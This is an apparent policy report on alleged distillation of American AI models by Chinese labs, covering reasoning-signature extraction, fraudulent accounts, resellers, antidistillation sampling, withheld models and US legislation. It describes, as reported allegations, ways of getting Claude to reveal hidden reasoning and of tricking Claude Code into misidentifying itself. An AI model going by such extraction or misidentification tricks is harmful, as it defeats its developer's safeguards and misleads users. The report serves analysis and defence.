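Claude's API is designed to hide the model's full reasoning. In its place, the API returns a coded reference, or signature, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic says Moonshot extracted the hidden reasoning by saving these signatures, opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn them back into the full text.

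Anthropic says the relayed requests included live credentials from several large Chinese companies, which an engineer had entered while building a system for a state-owned enterprise. It also says another user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Xian's joke came seven weeks before these claims, so it was not a reply to them. As with the other campaigns, outsiders can't check Anthropic's account.

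Anthropic doesn't say when the ten days fell or which Kimi model the customers had chosen. If Moonshot was still relaying requests after K3's launch, some people who tried K3 through Moonshot's service may have been judging Claude's answers. Tests run on the downloaded weights aren't affected.

These claims make it more plausible that K3 learned something from Claude, but from Opus rather than Fable. Opus models were available for months before K3's launch, and by Anthropic's count Moonshot had millions of exchanges with Claude in that time, so the timing doesn't rule out copying from Opus. But in the model card, K3 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on 33 of the 35 tests of reasoning, coding and agentic work. Moonshot chose the tests, but with a lead on nearly all of them, K3 must have gained much of its ability from other sources.

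### What would settle the question

Krywko points out that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history undisclosed, but Moonshot could largely settle whether K3 copied Fable by releasing scores for dated earlier versions of K3. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising chip software late in development, so earlier versions existed. If a version from before 9 June scores nearly as well as the final model, Fable contributed little. A jump in scores in July would make the charge much stronger, although Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could also cause one.

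Anthropic could publish the dates and numbers of the Fable exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, with sample prompts. It could also run a more direct test, because it holds Fable's answers and anyone can download K3. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it has never seen. Anthropic could compare the probability K3 assigns to Fable's answers to accounts linked to Moonshot with the probability it assigns to Fable's answers to similar requests from other customers. A clearly higher probability for the Moonshot-linked answers would be good evidence that K3 was trained on them or on close copies. Finding no difference would prove less, since Moonshot might have rewritten the answers, and later reinforcement learning can make the difference harder to detect.

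Even proof that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs would not show how much those outputs improved K3. To measure that, Moonshot would have to repeat the later stages of training without them and compare the results. This would be far cheaper than repeating pre-training, but Moonshot has no obvious reason to do it.

The timing objection doesn't apply to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, after Fable had been continuously available for more than three months. K3.1 Pro has as many layers as K3 and uses Kimi Delta Attention in the same number of them, which suggests Moonshot built on K3 instead of starting again. Many of the improvements may therefore come from later training, where a teacher model is most useful. But the longer access to Fable doesn't seem to have brought Moonshot much closer to the frontier. Lambert put the gap at three to five months when K3 came out, and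 in December Raschka used a different method to calculate a gap of 93 days for K3.1 Pro.

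## Blocking access: country bans, hidden reasoning and withheld models

If a few weeks of access are enough to collect a useful training set, a US company that wants to protect its models has to keep rivals out almost completely, and none has managed to. Companies have tried measures ranging from blocking whole countries to not selling a model at all.

### Country and ownership rules

OpenAI did not officially offer its services in China, but in 2024 many Chinese developers used them through virtual private networks and other means. That June, OpenAI warned these developers that it would start blocking their API traffic. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July and lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the countries affected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported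 that the reason for the decision was unclear.

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, which includes Taiwan and Singapore but not mainland China or Hong Kong. Anyone who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers access to it there, may lose their account. The list alone does not stop a Chinese company from using the API at an office in Singapore, but OpenAI's terms would still forbid the company from using the outputs to build a competing model.

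Anthropic closed this gap for Claude on 4 September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company controlled through ownership from a place where Claude isn't available, wherever the company operates. This covers firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. If a Beijing company owns a Cayman Islands company that owns a Singapore firm, the Singapore firm can't use Claude. A start-up with a 30% Chinese investor is below the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the investor had control in some other way. Anthropic's reasons included distillation, military use and Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect.

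Bans like these also help Chinese AI companies find customers. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba and Zhipu invited developers to switch to their models as soon as news of OpenAI's block came out. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of American products has spurred the growth of Chinese ones. The Chinese government had itself blocked the ChatGPT app, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes the API as a back door that developers had used to get around that block.

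The effect on distillation is harder to see. OpenAI's block made it hard for DeepSeek to test o1 from mainland China, but four months after the block began, researchers in Shanghai published their study using about 5,000 of o1's answers. Anthropic's ownership rule covers Alibaba, yet the heaviest use of Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba came in the summer of 2026, more than eight months after the rule was introduced.

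### Checking who the customer is

A company can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who its customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). By autumn 2026 OpenAI could also ask for business registration records. Its *API Organization Verification* says that the identity document must come from a supported country and that each person can verify only one account or organisation.

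The limit of one account per person matters most against a large campaign. In February, Anthropic alleged that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each account had required a different person's identity document, the labs or their resellers would have had to find about 24,000 willing people or forge documents.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic verifies every customer. OpenAI asks for verification only for certain products and models, and customers who fail can keep using whatever they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", with a photo document and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries and warns that it may ban accounts created in unsupported places. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the most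 common ways to set up fraudulent accounts.

Companies also look for suspicious patterns of use, but it is hard to do this without hurting honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. A company that closed every flagged account would lose about 11 honest customers for each distiller it removed. It could instead review the accounts by hand or wait for stronger evidence, but the distillers would keep collecting outputs in the meantime.

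### Why the blocks leak

Much of the traffic from China comes through transfer stations, businesses that buy or otherwise obtain access to American models and resell it. They serve ordinary programmers and researchers as well as AI labs. CNAS found one reseller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions. It also found an operator that listed the cost of bans among its normal business expenses. Such a business can pass this cost on to its customers and keep operating.

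Mixing the traffic also protects a distiller, because an account that sends a lab's requests alongside other people's translations and coding questions doesn't look like a lab's account. The company that runs the model can still read the prompts, but a single prompt usually looks innocent, and the company may not be able to connect it with thousands of similar ones from other accounts.

The connection is even harder to make when requests go through several companies. For example, a customer can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service without dealing with Anthropic. Legitimate routing services, such as OpenRouter, also pass each request to whichever company offers the best price or performance. The table summarises CNAS's account of what each business can see.

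| Business | What it can see | Why the information often stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, accounts and behaviour on its own service | US law may limit what it can share with competitors |
| Cloud company | The same, for models it hosts | It has promised its customers privacy |
| Routing service | Which customer sent each request | It has no duty to share this and earns money from volume |
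| Transfer station | Anything from very little to the full request | Its business depends on hiding its customers |

A cloud company could not easily drop its privacy promises. Amazon guarantees that it doesn't share customers' inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers. Banks and hospitals need this kind of assurance before they will send confidential material to an AI model. If Amazon let Anthropic read all the traffic to catch distillers, it would weaken one of these customers' main reasons for using the service.

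The legal obstacle is partly uncertainty. CNAS says companies worry that sharing information could break antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. It suggests that they exchange hashes, short codes calculated from the text of suspicious prompts. Two companies could then compare hashes to see whether they had received the same prompt, without showing each other the text.

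This would work well against a campaign that sends identical text everywhere. With an ordinary hash, however, changing one word gives a completely different code, and a lab can easily have a model reword its prompts. Codes that stay similar when the text is similar would catch more of the reworded prompts, but they would also reveal more about the prompts and match more innocent customers.

Lambert argues in Interconnects that fully preventing distillation seems almost impossible because people can reach a model in so many ways. He thinks getting access to a "banned" API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up, so restricting chip sales would have much more effect. That comparison seems right, but even a partial block can help by making outputs more expensive or delaying a campaign. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

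### Hiding the reasoning

A company can also let customers use a model but hide its reasoning. OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning since the model's launch. Google at first showed the reasoning of its Gemini models but quickly stopped, probably because it feared distillation, Lambert thinks. The change also hurt honest researchers, because some prominent early work on reasoning had relied on Gemini's traces, including the s1 model, which was trained on 1,000 of them.

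That experiment also shows why a company would want to hide its model's reasoning traces. A follower that gets only the final answers has to work out the method itself, or ask the model to write an explanation afterwards, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. Followers seem to want the real traces. CNAS cites a Google report of a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract them. Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of trying to reconstruct Claude's traces, and in September of succeeding.

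Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills much better than others. In mathematics, nearly everything worth copying is in the steps between the question and the answer. But when a model works as an agent, it has to send each command and file change to the customer's software, which carries them out. A record of those actions is a worked solution even without the reasoning between them. Anthropic says the Chinese labs mostly wanted agentic work from Claude. Labs can also use a model to grade answers or write practice problems without seeing its reasoning.

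Hiding reasoning traces is also less valuable once someone else publishes good ones. DeepSeek published them with R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI itself did so with gpt-oss that August. Since then, hiding traces has protected only the advantage of the best closed reasoning over the best open reasoning. That advantage may still be valuable to a frontier lab, but it is much smaller than the one OpenAI protected by hiding o1's reasoning in 2024.

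### Outputs that are harder to learn from

A more ambitious defence is to change a model's output so that people can still use it but a student model learns little from it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing such safeguards "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but gave no details or measurements.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could make a model's outputs less useful for distillation. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the method makes it favour those that would most harm a student model's training.

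To find them, the developer needs to know how each token would affect a student that trained on it. Let the student have parameters $\theta$ and let $\ell(\theta)$ be its error on some task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the token $y$ changes that error by about

$$\eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(y).$$

If this number is positive, learning from the token makes the student worse. Calculating it separately for every token in the vocabulary would be hopelessly slow. But the same product also describes how the probability of $y$ changes when the student's parameters move slightly in the direction that increases its error. So the developer can make a slightly damaged copy of the student and compare the two:

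$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)}(y) - \log p_\theta(y)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the amount of damage. A token with a high $\Delta$ is one that the damaged copy likes more than the healthy one does. If $p_T(y)$ is the probability that the teacher would normally give the token, it now chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

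$$p_T(y) \, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}.$$

The developer picks $\lambda$, the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The extra term doubles the weight of the second token, so the probabilities become about 43% and 57%. Either token might be fine for a reader, but over thousands of tokens these small changes add up to a text that trains a student model badly.

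In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on these altered traces did clearly worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. As Savani and colleagues made the defence stronger, the teacher's accuracy also fell, because it was choosing tokens it scored as less likely to be right. Each token also takes extra computation, since the developer has to run both the healthy and the damaged student.

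This method may not work well against a large lab. The developer doesn't have the follower's model, so it has to calculate $\Delta$ with a stand-in, and the harm may not carry over. The follower can also have its own model rewrite the traces before training, which may remove much of the pattern, or discard solutions that fail a check. The method also doesn't stop a follower from using the developer's model for grading. Making the teacher less accurate would not be enough either, since s1 learned a great deal from solutions that were often wrong.

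The harm to honest customers is the bigger commercial problem. A company that can't identify distillers would have to give everyone the less accurate answers, while one that can might as well close the distillers' accounts. The method makes most sense for accounts that are suspected but not proven to be distilling, because a wrongly suspected customer would get slightly worse answers instead of losing access. Even then, the company would have trouble defending the practice if paying customers found out it was secretly giving some of them worse answers.

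### Claude Mythos Preview

The surest way to stop rivals from collecting a model's outputs is to withhold the model from sale. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access through a programme called Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking ability. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes the programme as a group of dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia. They could use the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

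Restricting Mythos Preview to a few dozen known companies should have limited distillation, though that wasn't the stated reason. Those companies are much easier to watch than the general public, and transfer stations can't open accounts for a model that isn't on sale. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against the model.

Full withholding lasted 63 days. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange, and if a request looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

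This is another kind of withholding, applied to a skill instead of a whole model. A follower can still collect Fable's essays and code but should find examples of hacking much harder to collect. The only public report of a restriction stopping a particular Chinese lab's attempt is Anthropic's account of Zhipu giving up on those skills, and Anthropic built the safeguards.

If the report is true, it makes what happened next more interesting. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. Zhipu had deliberately added training data and practice environments for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So the company seems to have lost one source of training examples and found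 or made others. It may have taken longer as a result, but there is no way to tell from the outside. (Zhipu also held back the weights for a while because of the cybersecurity risk, so American companies aren't the only ones to withhold models.)

The US government's suspension of Fable in June is an even stricter case, since no customer anywhere could use the model until 1 July. The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. The suspension was too short to show how losing Fable affected Chinese labs. Chinese progress did not visibly pause, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 drew wide attention during the suspension for matching Opus 4.8 at agentic work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But Zhipu must have trained most or all of GLM-5.2 before the suspension began. Anthropic also found that weaker models,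 including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws that had worried the government, so withholding Fable couldn't deprive Chinese labs of that ability.

### The delay in cybersecurity

If withholding models slows followers, they should be further behind in hacking than in other skills, because Anthropic has guarded that skill most closely. They appear to be. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, an estimate that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026. For general capability, Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found an average lag of four months since January.

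However, open models were well behind in hacking before Anthropic withheld anything. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the simulated networks. In AISI's earlier tests of models from 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

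The table puts these estimates next to general ones from about the same time.

| Period | Delay in cybersecurity | Delay in general capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 to 10 months (AISI) | about 3 months (Epoch AI) |
| First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months (AISI) | 4 months (Edwards and Emberson) |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months (Barry) | about 3 months (Raschka) |

The extra delay in cybersecurity was roughly three to seven months in 2025 and three to four months in autumn 2026. It was shorter in between and grew again after Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that withholding models works, because the figures come from different tests and differences of a month or two between them don't mean much.

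Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. A jump that large would have widened the gap with followers even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone on the first day.

The dates are an even better reason for doubt. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So Barry's estimate mainly reflects how long Zhipu took to match models that anyone in a supported country could buy, and it can't show how long a follower takes to match a withheld one. AISI similarly warns that its own results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

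Some of the delay in cybersecurity may exist only because Chinese labs were slow to put much effort into it. In July the US and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. Yet K3 was close to those models on many general tests. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 for security work and got a much stronger hacking model a month after K3's launch.

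Anthropic doesn't claim to have held followers back for long. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the company expected other models to gain the same abilities, and that such models "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and their description of GLM-5.3 sounds more impressive than Barry's estimate does. The aim was to give defenders a head start, and they report that Glasswing's members used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Withholding a model can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow any Chinese lab.

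Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too. Those groups are unlikely to be among the few dozen partners given access to Mythos.

### Selling or withholding

Any customer could use Claude's outputs to train a rival model, but nearly all customers are worth far more to Anthropic than this is likely to cost it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above \$65 billion in August 2026, or about \$7.4 million an hour. The highest estimate of what MiniMax's Claude outputs would have cost at list price is \$8.1 million, little more than an hour's revenue. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to close the accounts of known distillers, which loses it almost nothing, but it would lose a great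 deal by turning away all its customers.

Withholding a top model could cost a lab a lot of revenue. Fable, for example, is priced at \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's other public models, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners* (2026). If a new top model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, keeping it off the market for 63 days would cost the company about \$1.1 billion at its August revenue rate.

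It isn't obvious what a company would gain commercially by withholding a model. Suppose a follower needs three months to copy a model once it can collect the outputs. If the leader releases the model immediately, it has three months to sell a better product than its rival's. If it waits two months, the follower catches up two months later, but the leader still has only three months of sales before that happens. If the follower doesn't depend on outputs and would have caught up in three months anyway, waiting leaves the leader with one month instead of three.

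Withholding a model makes more sense for a company that can use it privately in the meantime, for example to speed up its research or write training data for its next model. It also makes more sense for a government that cares about the lead and not about sales. Withholding helps both of them less if another company sells a comparable model, because followers can then learn from that one.

Lambert thinks an API is such a basic product that no leading lab will risk giving it up soon. He mentions the compromise of offering the best models only through a company's own applications. That would make large-scale collection slower and easier to spot, but customers could still save the text they received. He points out that Anthropic's February report didn't specify whether the labs had used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its programming tool. Limiting the best models to a company's own applications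 would also mean losing the business of software companies that build products on the API, some of which would probably switch to a Chinese open-weight model.

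## US government measures and China's reply

OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained to Congress because they can't keep Chinese labs from using models they sell to the public. The US government has issued many statements but imposed few penalties. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it could do to a Chinese lab | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, a White House memorandum | Federal agencies | Nothing directly | Issued 23 April |
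| H.R. 8283, a bill | Federal agencies, and anyone subject to US law if sanctions follow | Name it publicly, put it to a vote for the Entity List, freeze its assets | Not law by mid-November |
| Joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Nobody | Name it publicly | Published 8 September |
| Entity List | Companies that export US goods, software or technology | Cut off supplies | No listing for distillation by mid-October |
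| Emergency sanctions | US companies and people | Ban services to it, freeze its assets | A proposal |

### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) to the heads of departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Because it is an internal government document, it places no duty on AI companies, American or Chinese. According to Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that campaigns based mainly in China used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would share what it knew with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

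The last promise is the vaguest. IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger action, objects in *AI Distillation Attacks* that Kratsios named no legal powers and ignored the chips that labs need to use the outputs. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

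### What the bill would do

Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later.

The bill concerns "model extraction attacks". These are unauthorised attempts to extract the capabilities of a closed American model in order to build or improve another model. Any one of three further conditions is enough:

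1. The person gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. The person uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. The person breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train other models.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

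If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks or supplied the accounts for them. It would maintain a public list of attackers and report to Congress by 30 July. By the same date, a committee of officials would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The president could also freeze offenders' assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's cost at about $35 million up to 2031.

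Oddly, the compulsory vote covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. If the Commerce Department took its full 180 days, the committee would be voting on about a month of conduct and not on the campaigns that prompted the bill. (Officials can already list a company without the bill, and the president could impose the bill's sanctions for older attacks.)

### Who else the definition covers

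The third condition has drawn the most criticism. Critics cited by SUN MEDIA (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, point out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect alter the reach of a federal law by changing its terms. They want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the attackers list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

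The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical cases.

| Case | Under the bill | Under the critics' definition |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab collects millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts | An attack | An attack |
| A Canadian student with an ordinary account trains a small model on 1,000 answers, against the terms | An attack | Not an attack |
| An American student does the same | An attack, but the penalties apply only to foreigners | Not an attack |
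| A Chinese lab trains on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The bill is therefore less likely to punish American researchers than some fear, but it could still harm them indirectly. Many work with foreign colleagues, whom the bill does cover. University lawyers might also advise against ordinary distillation once Congress had called it an attack, and AI companies that have tolerated small projects might start to enforce their terms. American open-model developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, also rely on other models' outputs.

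The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, since all of them allegedly involved fraudulent accounts. But a lab could try to avoid it by buying the same outputs from an outside supplier and saying it knew nothing about the accounts.

### Where the bill and the sanctions stand

In June Huizenga offered the bill's text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By 15 October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Even if the House included Huizenga's text, the Senate would still have to agree to it. On 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A more modest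 bipartisan proposal would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

The administration has also been slow to use the powers it already has. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the administration threatened Moonshot with sanctions. By mid-October it had not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China were still recommending that the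 government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

The US government has been more willing to restrict chips, and announced further limits on 16 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). There is no comparable estimate of the delay from losing access to Claude.

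### Is distillation the core of the labs' strategy?

The government makes its boldest claim in the joint advisory, where the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of this. In April Kratsios had said that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance. The two statements are compatible, but the agencies give distillation a much larger role.

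The agencies support the claim with lists of American models and the skills that each lab allegedly took from them. They say the labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, used software that switched to another route when a company blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers in case the company had begun to tamper with them. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", and infer from this scale and the sophistication of the methods that distillation is the core of the labs' work.

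The inference is weak, because the volume of outputs is a poor guide to how much a lab gained from them. For example, 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, but five times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba is likewise a poor guide to how much Alibaba gained.

Some of the activity isn't distillation. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for software development and tried to trick it into identifying as a MiniMax product. Many American companies also use Claude Code for programming, presumably without such deception, and that is not generally considered copying Claude.

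The elaborate methods suggest that the labs value the outputs. CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't benefit these companies. That is a good argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation is central to their business. Companies buy many useful things that aren't central, especially cheap ones, and MiniMax's Claude outputs probably cost little compared with its research budget.

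CNAS also considers whether the pattern of Chinese models' strengths is evidence of distillation. These models come closer to American ones on practical programming tests than on ARC-AGI, a test made up of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because programming skill may be easier to extract. But labs with limited resources would also concentrate on skills that customers pay for, and CNAS concedes that outsiders can't distinguish the two explanations.

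Independent researchers such as Toner and Lambert give distillation a smaller role. Just Security, which favours sanctions, wrote before the advisory that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular lab. That is still true, because the agencies have since added names and techniques but no measurement of how much any lab relied on distillation.

In November, the House committees concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities, which is similar to the agencies' finding. The committees drew on the advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent, though they also received classified briefings. Classified evidence may justify the word "core", but "a useful supplement" fits the public evidence better.

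The agencies' recommendations are voluntary. They advise AI companies to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, to share what they find with other providers, and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers.

### What law a distiller breaks

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes in a report carried by AsiaOne. Whether a particular campaign breaks the law depends on what the lab takes and how.

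Copyright gives an American AI company little protection against distillation. US law requires a human author, so text that Claude writes by itself generally has no copyright owner. Trade secret law is more promising. The federal statute forbids acquiring secrets by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. An American company would argue that opening fake accounts is misrepresentation. A Chinese lab could reply that it was studying a product on general sale, and that answers sent to millions of customers aren't secret. The company would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning traces, which it tries to keep secret.

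IAPS wants Congress to declare that extraction attacks are connected to trade secret theft, which would help bring them under a 2022 sanctions law. IAPS would have little reason to propose this if existing law were clear. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that the ownership of the data in the companies' models is in dispute, which makes their own position awkward too.

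A breach of terms of service is usually a private contract dispute. The company can close the account and sue, but it has to prove its losses and collect the money from a firm in China. Breaking the terms is not normally a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

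Lying to get access is more serious. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud as well as unauthorised access, and that selling them may also be a crime. On this view, the risk of a criminal charge comes from how a lab got the text, not from training on it. Enforcement is harder when the people responsible are abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

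### The Entity List and emergency powers

Putting a lab on the Entity List is the obvious penalty, but it may not stop the lab from using an American model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently count API access as an item under export rules. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer receives only its answers. An American company might therefore be able to serve a listed lab legally, although it would have to screen its customers and would risk its reputation.

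Zhipu is an example of this limit. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, but Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026 to it.

CNAS proposes closing the gap through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat to prohibit dealings with particular foreigners. Under the plan, the president would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and forbid American AI and cloud companies to serve named Chinese labs. If the labs continued, the president would freeze their assets too, along with those of any company they own at least half of.

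OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve these labs, so a ban on services would mainly affect cloud companies and routing services, which have less reason to look for distillers and would face penalties for serving them. But a lab that bought access through a reseller would still appear to be a different customer.

Freezing a lab's assets would have much wider effects. Just Security warns that it would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. For example, if the president froze Moonshot's assets, the large companies that need its agreement to sell access to Kimi K3 could not pay it without government permission. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A court might have to decide whether a model's answers or its published weights qualify.

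H.R. 8283 would permit sanctions under IEEPA without requiring them. Just Security sees this discretion as a strength because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if the labs stopped distilling US models. The discretion also makes it easy to do nothing, as the administration's decision not to list DeepSeek suggests.

### Warning other companies

Both NSTM-4 and the advisory encourage companies to warn each other about distillation campaigns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

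Competitors who agree not to serve a customer may violate antitrust law. Telling a rival that 500 accounts share a stolen credit card is very different from agreeing that nobody will sell to a certain start-up, but lawyers may worry that the first could lead to the second. According to Just Security, narrow information sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers will probably restrict it until the government issues guidance.

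In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress wrote an exemption into law the following year. Distillation doesn't fit that exemption neatly, because a distiller misuses a commercial service instead of breaking into a network.

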